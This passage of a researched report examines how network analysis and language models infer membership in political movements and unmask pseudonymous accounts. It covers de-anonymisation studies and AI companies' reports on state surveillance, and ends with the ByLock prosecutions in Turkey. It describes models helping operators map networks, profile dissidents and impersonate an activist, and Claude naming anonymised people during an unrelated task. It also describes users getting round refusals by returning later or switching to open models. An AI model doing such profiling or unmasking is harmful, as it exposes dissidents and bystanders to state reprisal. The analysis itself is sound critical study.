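The study is old, and its program mostly counted words and hashtags. A current language model can interpret oblique or sarcastic posts that such a program would miss, so the 68 percent figure may well be too low today. Better interpretation of posts still doesn't help with people who haven't written anything political.

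More recent work on text has the same problem. Baran (2022), in *POLiTweets dataset and semi-automatic method for political leaning discovery*, predicted the party affiliation of Polish Twitter users from only 13 posts, with an F1-score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.85. But the posts have to address important or controversial topics, and someone who has written 13 of those is already politically engaged. The labels came from a rule of thumb that agreed with human annotators 95 percent of the time, so a small part of the score may come from reproducing the rule's mistakes.

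Cohen and Ruths suggested that whom quiet users follow and how their neighbours behave might reveal traits that their posts don't. Liu, Singh and Tian tried a similar approach in *Information Exposure From Relational Background Knowledge on Social Media*. About 40 percent of Facebook and Twitter users rarely or never post. To guess a hidden trait of such a person, the method builds a community around them, adding neighbours for as long as this raises the share of the community's ties that stay inside it. A program then learns from the members who have made the trait public and uses this to guess the trait of the person who hasn't.

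This method is more careful than copying the majority, because it can label a man a doctor if his profile resembles those of the doctors in his community, even when most of its members are writers. Liu and colleagues report that it works on passive users as well as active ones, and conclude that sharing less does not necessarily improve privacy. But it needs neighbours who state the trait openly. People in most places do this for their occupation, but few would declare support for a banned movement, and those few would be a poor guide to those who kept quiet.

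### Putting names to accounts

Guessing what an account's owner believes is only part of mapping a movement, because the owner may be using a pseudonym, as Boris does. An outsider can see that his account is an administrator but couldn't arrest him without finding out who he is.

The groups a person joins can be enough to identify them. Of the eleven people in the table who left any trace, nine have a unique combination of marks, and Ada and Dmitri share the same one. Five columns allow 32 combinations, while 20 groups would allow more than a million. Wondracek and colleagues showed in 2010 that this works on a real social network. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding as showing that a user's groups are often enough to identify the user uniquely.

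Older methods of this kind needed structured data, such as lists of groups or film ratings. With ordinary posts, someone had to spend hours reading and searching for a match, so few people were worth the effort. Lermen and colleagues tested whether large language models could do this work instead. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed names, links and handles, and gave an AI agent with web search a description of each person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67 percent), named the wrong person 25 times, and mostly declined to answer in the remaining cases. When it did name someone, it was right 90 percent of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

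The researchers say the edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, as one would expect of people who had chosen to publish their identity. A harder test used interviews that Anthropic, an AI company, had released with identifying details partly removed. The agent apparently identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, got 2 wrong, and gave no name for the other 22. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, so even the 9 are uncertain.

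For a larger test, Lermen and colleagues replaced the agent with a fixed sequence of steps. One language model condenses a person's posts into a list of revealing details, a search finds the most similar profiles in a large pool, and another model compares the candidates and scores its confidence in the match. The system gives no answer when the score falls below a chosen threshold. They matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99 percent precision, the system found 45.1 percent of the matches, compared with 0.1 percent for an adaptation of an older method. Similarity search alone found 4.4 percent, so most of the improvement came from the model's comparison of candidates.

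Recall fell slowly as the candidate pool grew. At 90 percent precision, it was 68.3 percent with 1,000 candidates and 55.2 percent with 89,000. The researchers extrapolate that recall would be about 45 percent with a million candidates, but no one has tested this.

People who write little are much harder to identify than people who write a lot. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split the activity of Reddit users between different film forums and tried to match the halves. At 90 percent precision, the system matched 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves, and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. The risk of identification is greatest for someone like Boris if he has been posting under the same pseudonym for years. Affiliation inference, by contrast, makes most of its mistakes about people who post little.

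### When most targets have no match

In the LinkedIn test, every person had a matching account somewhere in the pool. Someone mapping a movement couldn't count on that, since many of the pseudonymous accounts would belong to people who don't appear in whatever list of named people the mapper has. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this case:

Precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match. Of those targets, T is the share the system identifies correctly, and M is the share it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of people without a match for whom the system names somebody anyway. As π shrinks, the last term dominates, for the same reason that searching a whole city flags mostly outsiders.

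Lermen and colleagues report that the system still finds at least 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision when only one target in 10,000 has a match. The data behind this claim are thin. To reach that precision, the system can wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the people without a match. The test included roughly 5,000 such people, too few to measure such a low rate. At the strictest setting, the system must have named none of them, but this could easily happen even if the true rate were one in 2,000, which would put precision below 2 percent. The researchers present the broader claim as a conjecture, and it should remain one until somebody tests it on many more people.

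### Identification from weak cues

A second 2026 study, *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* by Ko, Jeong and colleagues, had similar results. It revisited a well-known test in which researchers had re-identified anonymous Netflix customers from their film ratings. The agent received a few of one customer's ratings, with some scores and dates slightly altered, and had to find that customer among 1,000 anonymous records.

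With only two ratings, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.0 or 60.2 percent for the older hand-built method, depending on its settings. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 averaged 53.3 percent and varied widely between runs, so only the GPT-5 agent beat the older method. With eight ratings, both agents and the older method exceeded 97 percent. The agents therefore matter most where evidence is sparse or where nobody has the expertise to build a method by hand.

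Ko and colleagues also used search histories that AOL released in 2006. They excluded people who had searched for their own names and chose 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or interests. An agent with web access identified 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because the researchers chose histories rich in clues, this one-in-four rate is not an estimate of how many ordinary users an agent could identify. No single clue was enough to identify anyone. In one case, the combination of a specialised profession, some local institutions and a taste for certain venues left only one candidate.

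Their third test gave agents two related sets of records, one anonymised and one with names. Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous person to the right name in 16 of 20 cases, even though its task was harmless and did not call for identifying anyone. GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20 when explicitly asked to identify the person. A researcher who asked an assistant to find themes in anonymised interviews with protesters might therefore get names back without wanting them. Telling the agents to protect privacy suppressed the linking but made them somewhat worse at their task.

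### What a wrong name does to a map

Suppose a map contains 200 pseudonymous accounts and the Hacker News results carry over to it, which is a generous assumption. An agent would name 134 accounts correctly and about 15 incorrectly. The map would then attribute a stranger's ties to each of the 15 people wrongly named. Someone who has never heard of the movement could appear at its centre, and she would struggle to defend herself because she has no follows or photographs of her own to explain.

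Misidentifying people adds to the error of wrongly labeling them as members. In the invented channel example, 43 percent of the people flagged were members. If 90 percent of the names were right and the two kinds of error were unrelated, about 39 percent of the entries would show a real member under the correct name.

The two 2026 studies tested whether a model could identify the person behind an account, not whether it could work out who knows whom or who belongs to a group. Ko and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models inferred traits such as political leaning from text. That is closer to inferring affiliation, but it still concerns one person at a time, and having a political leaning doesn't mean belonging to a particular movement. The 2026 studies are therefore good evidence that accounts can now be named cheaply, though they provide no evidence that a model can tell who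 is a member of a movement.

### What counted as a right answer

Every one of these scores depends on how the researchers decided what the truth was.

| Study | What the program had to guess | Where the right answer came from |
|---|---|---|
| Zheleva and Getoor | Country, political views | The user's own profile |
| Briola and colleagues | Politicians followed | The user's actual follows |
| Cohen and Ruths | Democrat or Republican | Public office, the user's own profile, or strangers' reading of up to ten tweets |
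| Baran | Polish party affiliation | A rule of thumb, checked against human annotators |
| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News tests | Identity | A link that the user had posted |
| Ko and colleagues, Netflix test | Identity | The record from which the researchers took the clues |

Most of the known answers in these experiments come from people who were willing to publish them. Zheleva and Getoor warned that people who hide a fact may differ from those who disclose it, giving the example of age, which older people are more likely to hide than young people. The difference could be extreme under a government that punishes dissent. Loyalists would declare their views while most opponents hid theirs, so a program would be trained on only the few opponents bold enough to identify themselves.

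Nobody in these experiments was trying to defeat the program, either. Zheleva and Getoor chose their "private" users at random from people who had disclosed everything. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for this reason, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real targets, because a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often about an average user. That seems fair for people who are merely discreet, but less convincing for people who post false details, such as an organiser who claims a different city or profession, because those details could match another real person.

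The samples were also far more balanced than the population in a real search would be. Cohen and Ruths used roughly equal numbers from each party, and the Netflix test always included a match, so neither score measures accuracy when the people being sought are rare.

The table also has no row for membership. None of these studies asked a movement whom it recognised as a participant. They measured country, stated politics, party, follows and identity, and someone mapping a movement might treat any of these as membership. To test membership, researchers would need a reliable list from inside a movement, and movements with something to fear have good reason not to keep one.

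## Systems in use, as shown by audits, leaks and AI companies' records

The services that watch opposition movements seldom publish the lists they compile of a movement's members. Outsiders know about mapping in practice largely from leaked documents and from reports by the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic about accounts they have banned. These records are good evidence of what people wanted from a map and which parts of the work they gave to software, but they contain almost nothing about how often the resulting lists were wrong.

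### Police reading protest posts

In December 2025 a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department warned other American police agencies in a confidential bulletin that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking AI data centers. Fusion centers form a national network through which local, state and federal police share intelligence. The Intercept obtained the bulletin and described it in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026).

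The office's stated reason was a physical and cyber threat to infrastructure in the region. Its evidence came from news reports and social media posts, including an unnamed user's wish to burn down data centers, a Facebook meme, and references to a fictional anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*. The office acknowledged that it had no specific information about any plan to attack a data center in the area, but warned that three planned sites could become targets of future protests.

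It also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. (The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and peaceful assembly.) Would-be attackers are presumably so rare among people who post angrily online that most of those flagged would be harmless, as in the search of a whole city. The police could still argue that someone who attacks a data center may well have protested against it first.

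Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told Sledge and Biddle that he was troubled by the association of AI sceptics with terrorists, and called the sceptics' concerns legitimate and popular. Pennsylvania had a similar case in 2010, when its governor apologised because the state's homeland security department had paid a private firm for reports on advocacy groups, including opponents of fracking.

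The Philadelphia office was reading posts but not mapping who knows whom. However, a bulletin like this gives people who map networks a reason to start from one person rather than another. Once protest counts as a sign of extremism, a tie to a protester becomes a reason to look at someone else.

### Tools for sale

Some governments buy their monitoring from private companies. In February 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a brochure from the surveillance vendor S2T Unlocking Cyberspace that reporters had found in leaked Colombian military files. The advertised services included entering private WhatsApp and Telegram groups with fake accounts, collecting their member lists, and then compromising people's devices. Such a list would be stronger evidence of membership than a follow or a photograph, but it would only show who belonged to the chat group.

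In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that it believes S2T or someone acting for it was using. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the user was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. The user gave Claude, Anthropic's model, about 25 posts at a time and asked for each writer's demographic group, location and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each answer. The platform also sorted users in the diaspora into supporters and opponents of the government, and produced briefings in formal Arabic that resembled official reports.

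This is affiliation inference from text, and it has the same weaknesses as the older classifiers that sorted Americans into Democrats and Republicans. The platform's six demographic groups were urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural, and a student from Tehran who now lives in Berlin could belong to three of them. Dividing exiles into supporters and opponents provides no category for a reporter like Ivo, or for someone who left Iran for a job and rarely thinks about its government. The confidence ratings don't solve this, because a rating means little until somebody compares it with known answers.

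Anthropic found the platform in its pilot stage and saw no evidence that anyone had used the later stages described in the brochure against real targets. The user had also prepared more than 255 synthetic accounts and had Claude write posts for personas on both sides of Iranian politics. Anthropic suspects the posts were meant to make fake accounts convincing enough to enter the groups being watched, but could not confirm this.

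OpenAI had found a comparable product more than a year earlier. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a cluster of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and debug code for a social media monitoring tool. According to the pitches, the tool looked for discussions of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and sent its findings to the Chinese authorities. The operators used ChatGPT to proofread claims that these findings had reached embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. They also used it to translate screenshots, some of which announced protests for Uyghur rights in Western cities.

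OpenAI saw no evidence that the monitoring tool ran on OpenAI's models. The model that appeared most often in the code was a small version of Llama, which Meta makes and anyone can download and run on their own machine. OpenAI could not tell whether anybody had deployed the code, and it could not verify the claims in the pitches, which the sellers had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts whose vocabulary suggested a link to China's public security system. They asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system that would automatically collect "harmful" information from "key persons" on social media, store it and send out warnings. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not suggest how to collect it. The operator of such a system has to choose the key persons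 before it starts, so any mistake in that list would affect everything the system stores.

### From a mass of posts to a short list

The clearest case of network analysis in Anthropic's report involves two connected units that the company links with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit, which had offices across the provinces and seven departments, used Claude to run social network analysis on 155,216 tweets. This identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts, which Anthropic says the unit selected for monitoring.

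A list that short could be quite accurate, because prominent exiles tend to state their politics openly and classifiers do best on such people. Errors are more likely further down, among accounts that the analysis ranked as close to the opposition. If the analysis counted replies as ties, which is common with tweets, someone like Jonas, who spent his evenings arguing with dissidents, would look like one of their associates.

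The unit also decided what counted as opposition. Anthropic writes that the unit asked Claude to assess what the unit itself "regarded as opposition sentiment". That might or might not include a shopkeeper's complaint about prices. Without knowing the unit's definition, nobody outside it could say how many of the 39 accounts were mistakes.

The same organisation claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, or about 17 a day. That seems feasible for a body of its size, but the figure is its own, and agencies have reason to impress their superiors. In a Russian example reported in CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI found that the operators of an influence campaign had asked ChatGPT to help them find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them.

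The second Iranian unit, based in Qom, relied on Claude for its engineering, including building software that collected users' identities from major social networks and linked messaging accounts to real people. Both units fed data into the same central case-management system. A person's file held their national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab labelled "action".

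Lermen and colleagues had to match pseudonymous accounts to names by comparing what people wrote, whereas a state can check a phone number or an ID number against its own records. A state may therefore misidentify fewer people in its maps than the academic results suggest. Official records don't help with the other kind of error, which is wrongly labelling a correctly identified person as a member.

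Another user with links to Iran built software to analyse an export of a private Telegram group with 244 members, including a network analysis of the membership. Anthropic does not identify the group, so it may have had nothing to do with politics. Shared membership ties every member to every other, giving 29,646 identical ties that cannot be used to rank anyone. To rank the members, the software would have needed other data, such as who replies to whom. A ranking based on replies favours people who write a lot over people who make decisions elsewhere.

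Anthropic linked three sets of activity to municipal police and state security bodies in China engaged in "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. One user had Claude produce guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Some were to be intercepted before they could present a petition, and others were to be coercively summoned or have their movements and communications closely monitored. Being likely to petition was enough to put someone on a list, although in the Lantern Assembly even a signature on a petition was weak evidence of anything beyond sympathy.

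Anthropic's report calls this user a police academy student in one passage and a police academic in another. It does not make clear whether the ten names were meant for an operation or an exercise, a difference that matters greatly to the people named.

A second account in the group belonged to a local state security bureau that produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad. The bureau used it to ask for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anyone who knows a march's route in advance can station a photographer along it. The photographs would show committed activists alongside people who were there for other reasons, such as to drive a sister home. The bureau's reports described Uyghur advocacy as adjacent to terrorism, so people could be linked to terrorism for attending a cultural event.

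### Who paid and who organised

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes ChatGPT users with apparent links to Chinese government entities. One asked ChatGPT to identify the funding sources of an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. Each user started with a known account or petition and wanted the names of people connected to it, which amounts to requesting a very small map. The requests concern funding and coordinating, the two claims on the ladder most likely to attract a government's attention.

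ChatGPT returned only publicly available information, which did not include the names of the funders or organisers. OpenAI doesn't describe either answer as a refusal, and the names may have been missing because they weren't in any public source the model consulted. If an organiser had put her name at the top of the petition, ChatGPT might well have returned it. An assistant that gives out whatever is public protects people only to the extent that they have hidden their identities, and an agent that can connect scattered clues, as in the 2026 de-anonymisation studies, would weaken even that protection.

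Another user, probably connected to a government entity, asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk. The proposal did not define "Uyghur-related", which could cover a Uyghur activist, her Chinese husband and a colleague who once booked a train ticket for her. ChatGPT helped with the proposal, but the user did not ask it to build the system, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built it.

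### Ties as leverage

In the invented examples so far, a tie has served as evidence about a person's views. Some of the people in these records wanted to use ties to put pressure on someone instead.

Anthropic describes an operation aligned with the Chinese government that targeted Uyghurs in Syria. Software separate from Claude extracted conversations in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. The operators then used Claude to match identities across platforms, map networks, and profile people who might be easier to recruit because of money trouble, separation from their families or political disillusionment. Claude also drafted messages in Syrian Arabic for operators who didn't know the language, and translated the replies as they came in. The operators aimed to pay people with access to Uyghur armed units for information about those units.

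China's government designates those units, which had recently joined the new Syrian army, as terrorists. Most governments would want intelligence about an armed group they considered hostile. But the same operators also watched Uyghur journalists abroad and planned to silence them through mass complaints to platforms, which is hard to describe as counterterrorism.

The operators singled out people who still had relatives in Xinjiang, the region of China where most Uyghurs live. Anthropic notes that this kind of leverage works only in coordination with security services inside China. It also works whether or not the map is right about a person's politics, because it depends on where her relatives live, which she can't dispute as she might a false label of militant.

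OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives further examples of pressure through relatives and acquaintances. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports mentioned targeting dissidents' families and making false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. In one case, plain-clothes officers had reportedly put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. For this kind of pressure, the useful ties on a network map are those outside the movement, such as ties to family, employers and landlords.

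OpenAI could check some of these claims. The reports described a website with personal information about more than 20 dissidents, whose name matched that of a site the company had exposed in 2024. They also described a campaign to convince people that a living dissident had died, and earlier news coverage confirms that false obituaries had circulated. OpenAI could not confirm that provincial teams had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families that users can run on their own computers, so it is uncertain how much of the profiling, if any, relied on AI.

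### An opposition group with files of its own

Anthropic linked one operation that built files to an opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), rather than to a government. At least four of the people involved worked for media outlets of the MEK's political wing. Notes about a committee's approval suggested direction from above, but Anthropic could not verify how much control the leadership had over the operation.

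The operation collected material from more than 500 social media channels and built detailed profiles of people inside Iran. It grouped them by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, probably to address each group differently. Carpenter's petition organisers also kept records of possible supporters, but those people had signed a petition, while there is no sign that the Iranians had given any consent.

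The operation also copied the Telegram account of a real activist and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts, so that it could imitate his style in live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware of this. The operators then analysed about 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of people. The contacts ended up in the files because they trusted the activist. In a relational map, he would be the seed and they would be one hop away.

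Iran's security services would find such files extremely useful if they obtained them, because the files already sort people by politics and list previous arrests. An underground opposition's need to find supporters, which the MEK's sympathisers might cite, would justify some record-keeping, but hardly a conversation in which people reveal their opinions to an impostor.

### What the models refused

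Both companies report refusals but rarely give numbers. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits surveillance and profiling without consent, and the company says every surveillance case in its report broke the policy.

| Case | Reported by | What the model did | What it refused or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool advertised as serving Chinese authorities | OpenAI | Wrote pitches, debugged code, translated protest announcements | No refusal reported |
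| Funders of an X account, organisers of a petition | OpenAI | Returned public information | The answers included no funders or organisers |
| System to watch "key persons" | OpenAI | Gave general advice on storing data | Ideas for collecting the data |
| "Cyber special operations" | OpenAI | Edited status reports | Planning a campaign against a Japanese politician |
| Profiling platform linked to S2T | Anthropic | Classified people from their posts, wrote posts for personas | No refusal reported |
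| Iranian security units | Anthropic | Wrote surveillance software, analysed tweets | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda |
| Ten citizens named for "control" | Anthropic | Produced the guidance | An earlier request for a weekly report |
| Uyghurs in Syria | Anthropic | Mapped networks, profiled people, drafted recruitment messages | Covert interrogation, fake personas on a large scale |
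| Operation linked to the MEK | Anthropic | Analysed messages, impersonated an activist | No refusal reported |

Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests to profile people more often than their requests to build profiling tools. This is understandable, because a request for a file on a named dissident has an obvious purpose, while a web page for viewing case records looks much the same whether the cases are patients or suspects. But the tools may do more harm. Refusing to write one profile protects one person for the moment, while a working case-management system can hold files on thousands of people and be used by officers who have never opened Claude.

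Models don't recognise profiling as reliably as the Iranian case might suggest. Claude classified people's politics for the S2T platform and profiled Uyghurs according to their vulnerabilities. In another Chinese operation, it helped to write dossiers on religious leaders and members of the diaspora, using templates with a section for exploitable leverage. The subjects ranged from Catholic cardinals to private citizens.

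Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards performed unevenly. In one of the stability maintenance cases, Claude complied through many sessions without any intervention. For a related Iranian case that mostly concerned malware, the company reports that Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests, but these were the easiest to recognise. Claude was less consistent with the rest of the work.

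A refusal also did not necessarily stop the project. ChatGPT declined to help plan the campaign against the Japanese politician, but the user returned about two weeks later with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching posts online that did not appear to come from its models, though hardly anyone had viewed them.

### What the companies could not see

These reports cannot be used to estimate how common such mapping is. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, and OpenAI calls its October 2025 selection a "limited snapshot". Neither company's report would include legitimate uses, such as a human rights investigator using Claude to trace an army's chain of command or a historian working with a table of revolutionary clubs.

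The choice of countries in OpenAI's reports on misuse is also unlikely to be neutral. OpenAI presents its cases as part of an argument for "democratic AI" against authoritarian uses. It also doesn't allow access from China, so Chinese officials break its rules by using ChatGPT for any purpose. A police force with a lawful contract would be much less likely to appear in such a report. The Philadelphia bulletin became public only through a leak, although the office was monitoring lawful speech.

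Both companies have a commercial interest in appearing vigilant, and outsiders can't read the conversations to check what the companies report. Some details have independent support. The S2T platform closely resembled the product in the brochure that Forbidden Stories had described three years earlier, and OpenAI matched several of the law enforcement user's claims to material that anyone can find online.

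Attribution is more doubtful. Anthropic is highly confident about the Iranian units, but has only low confidence that the operators in the Uyghur case were contractors working for Chinese state security rather than a state body acting directly. According to the Straits Times' *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations*, China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of Anthropic's report and that China opposes "distortion of facts and smears". This general denial doesn't address any of the surveillance cases.

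Little is known about what happened to the people on the lists. An AI company can see a user ask for ten names to be sorted into categories, but not whether police then act on the result. The law enforcement user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. OpenAI could not confirm this, and nothing in its account suggests that a model had identified her. The records show that people tried to use AI to select targets and in some cases succeeded. It is unclear from them how much harm followed, or how much of it would have happened without AI.

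### Cheaper surveillance and open models

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, argues in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases fit this view, since nearly all the targets belong to communities the same governments have pursued for decades, including Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong practitioners and Iranian exiles. Anthropic also reports that a Chinese religious affairs unit which once needed many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month.

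However, the evidence that targets have not changed is partly circular, because Anthropic attributes some operations to a state on the basis that their targets match that state's known priorities. If a government began to map a group it had previously ignored, investigators would find the operation harder to attribute and might leave it out.

Lower costs can also change who gets mapped, even when the target movement stays the same. Suppose a service that watches a movement of 1,000 members can afford 100 files a year. It will presumably choose the people it considers leaders. If AI cuts the cost of a file by 95 percent, the same budget pays for 2,000 files. Even if the service finds every member, half of the files will be about outsiders. The service then has files on ordinary members and outsiders it would previously have ignored.

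According to Anthropic, a single consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to develop a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can infer clandestine meetings, flag people who use encryption, and write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the dossier component. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Mali's security services detaining and abducting opposition figures.

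This platform relies on private communications instead of public traces, and its errors would be different. It might mistake someone for an organiser because they use encryption, when they only want privacy, or mistake two people for conspirators because their phones were at the same bus stop at the same time. It also reaches far more people, including Lina, who stays off every page and channel but would appear in the system as soon as she switched on a phone.

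Claude designed the software, but models on the intelligence service's own machines write the dossiers, so the platform kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account. Klein told Axios that other actors had also moved to open models, which they can download and run themselves, when Anthropic's safeguards or bans caused too much trouble. The code for the monitoring tool in the "Peer Review" case already referred to an open model in early 2025.

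The move to locally run models is not complete. In June 2026, OpenAI remarked that the Chinese operators it had just banned were using American AI, although other evidence suggested a preference for Chinese models run locally. It couldn't say why. Perhaps the American models were better at English, or the operators just liked them. As long as such operators use hosted models, the companies can observe and refuse them. If they switch to local models, the companies will have fewer cases to report, which could easily be mistaken for a decline in surveillance.

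*How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) argues that frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, should help curb the misuse of American technology by governments that repress people across borders. The companies' own cases suggest that when they intervene matters a great deal. Anthropic banned the account linked to S2T while the platform was still a pilot, but in Mali the intelligence service already had a system that no longer depended on Claude.

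## Cases of people punished or listed for their connections

AI companies rarely learn what happens to the people on a list, but court files and official inquiries sometimes record it. In most of the cases below, someone treated a trace that supports a modest claim on the ladder, such as following or attending, as proof of a much bigger one. The cases aren't a representative sample, because a wrongly listed person usually enters the record only by contesting the listing or when the authorities recheck their own work.

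### Turkey's ByLock users

On July 15, 2016, part of the Turkish army attempted a coup in which more than 250 people died. The government blamed the movement of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in Pennsylvania, and considers the movement a terrorist organisation. Prosecutors charged thousands of people with membership in it because they had apparently used an encrypted messaging app called ByLock.

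The data in this case came from a server and was not public. Turkey's intelligence agency accessed the app's main server in Lithuania in early 2016, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). This report includes the case because the authorities later counted some of their own mistakes, which people who map movements rarely do.

To find the users, the agency identified nine internet addresses that the server used. Investigators then searched Turkish service providers' records for connections to those addresses and matched the connections to phone and broadband subscribers. The method missed anyone who always connected through a VPN, a service that hides a user's address, so it worked least well on the most careful users. A broadband subscription also identifies only the person who pays the bill, who may not be the person who used the app.

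Several totals were in circulation, and they counted different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 500,000 to 1 million | Downloads claimed by websites that offered the app, which nobody verified |
| 215,092 | Accounts registered on the server |
| 129,862 | Users on the list that the agency shared in March 2017 |
| 11,480 | People whom the authorities took off the list in December 2017 |
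| About 100,000 | Users whom the authorities had identified, as the European Court put it in 2023 |

Reuters' *Turkey to review 11,480 cases linked to app used by coup suspects* (2017) gives the second figure as the number of users identified by then. A later expert report explained that it was the number of registrations.

The authorities claimed that everyone who used ByLock was a member of the movement. They had some evidence. Users had to exchange codes before they could talk, which would suit a secretive organisation. One of the earliest accounts belonged to Gülen's private secretary. The agency judged that about 15 million of the 17 million messages it recovered concerned the movement's business.

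A police report went further and said it was physically impossible for a non-member to use the app. That is hard to believe, because anyone could download it from Google's app store for about two years. The defence submitted a report by two Turkish experts, who found that many other apps had similar features and that conversations about unrelated matters undermined the claim that only members used the app.

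The police report also noted that 5,922 of 8,723 people charged with belonging to the movement's secret structure in law enforcement were ByLock users. This figure measures recall (the share of alleged members who used the app), but a court needs to know precision (the share of app users who were members). If using the app led to some of the charges, the figure is also partly circular.

On the ladder, using ByLock was probably better evidence than following an open page, because users needed a contact's code before talking to them. But the courts treated it as proof of "belongs to", specifically membership of an armed terrorist organisation, an offence that requires intent. According to Statewatch's *ByLock prosecutions and the right to fair trial in Turkey*, the country's highest courts consistently held that using the app was enough for a conviction without other evidence. Officials replied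 that nobody had been prosecuted for merely downloading it, and that each case needed evidence of actual use.

### One teacher and 11,480 phone numbers

The offence carries five to ten years in prison under the Turkish criminal code. Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a state school teacher in Kayseri, lost his job within two weeks of the coup attempt. In September 2016 a police report on 147 dismissed teachers identified him as a ByLock user, without explaining what the app was or how the police knew. The report also cited that he belonged to a teachers' union and an educators' association. The police arrested him the next day.

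Yalçınkaya said he had never heard of ByLock. The case against him also included his account at a bank linked to the movement. He said he had opened it to receive his pay for a school project run jointly with the education ministry. His other ties had similarly ordinary explanations, but they all looked like further evidence against him once the police had labelled him a ByLock user.

In December 2017, the Ankara prosecutor's office announced that 11,480 phone numbers had connected to ByLock's server without their owners' knowledge, because another app, Mor Beyin ("Purple Brain"), had redirected them. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *First releases made in ByLock cases, many others expected to follow*, a follower of Gülen had written Mor Beyin. If the app was meant to hide real ByLock users among innocent people, it used the tactic Nagaraja simulated, in which a community escapes detection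 by forming a few ties with outsiders, and in this case the outsiders suffered the consequences.

Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Ankara prosecutor demands release of 1,000 FETÖ suspects after Bylock investigation* that the chief prosecutor said he would seek the release of about 1,000 prisoners unless there was other evidence against them. Courts freed about a dozen in the first two days. One person affected by the announcement, a newspaper accountant, had by then spent 266 days in jail, according to Bianet.

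The 11,480 are about 9 percent of the March 2017 list. This is a rough error rate, because the authorities checked that list against further internet records before they removed anyone. It also covers only people wrongly recorded as using the app. Nobody has counted the ByLock users who did not belong to the movement, or who belonged without knowing of any crime.

The European Court ruled on Yalçınkaya's case in September 2023. It found that Turkish courts had attached guilt to ByLock use almost automatically, without establishing what he had known or intended. It also found his trial unfair, because the authorities had withheld the raw data, saying it contained information about other suspects, and the courts had neither explained why it was withheld nor dealt properly with doubts about its integrity. The court held that using his union and association memberships as supporting evidence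 violated his freedom of association.

The European Court of Human Rights described the problem as systemic, and about 8,500 similar applications were already waiting, according to its *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2023). The court did not say that Yalçınkaya was innocent or that ByLock evidence was worthless.

The pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah reported that Turkey's justice minister responded by saying the European Court could not rule impartially. In September 2024 a court in Kayseri retried Yalçınkaya and convicted him again. The European Court found similar violations in more than 200 further cases in July 2025, so its first judgment had evidently not changed how Turkish courts treated the evidence.

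### Charts shown to the press

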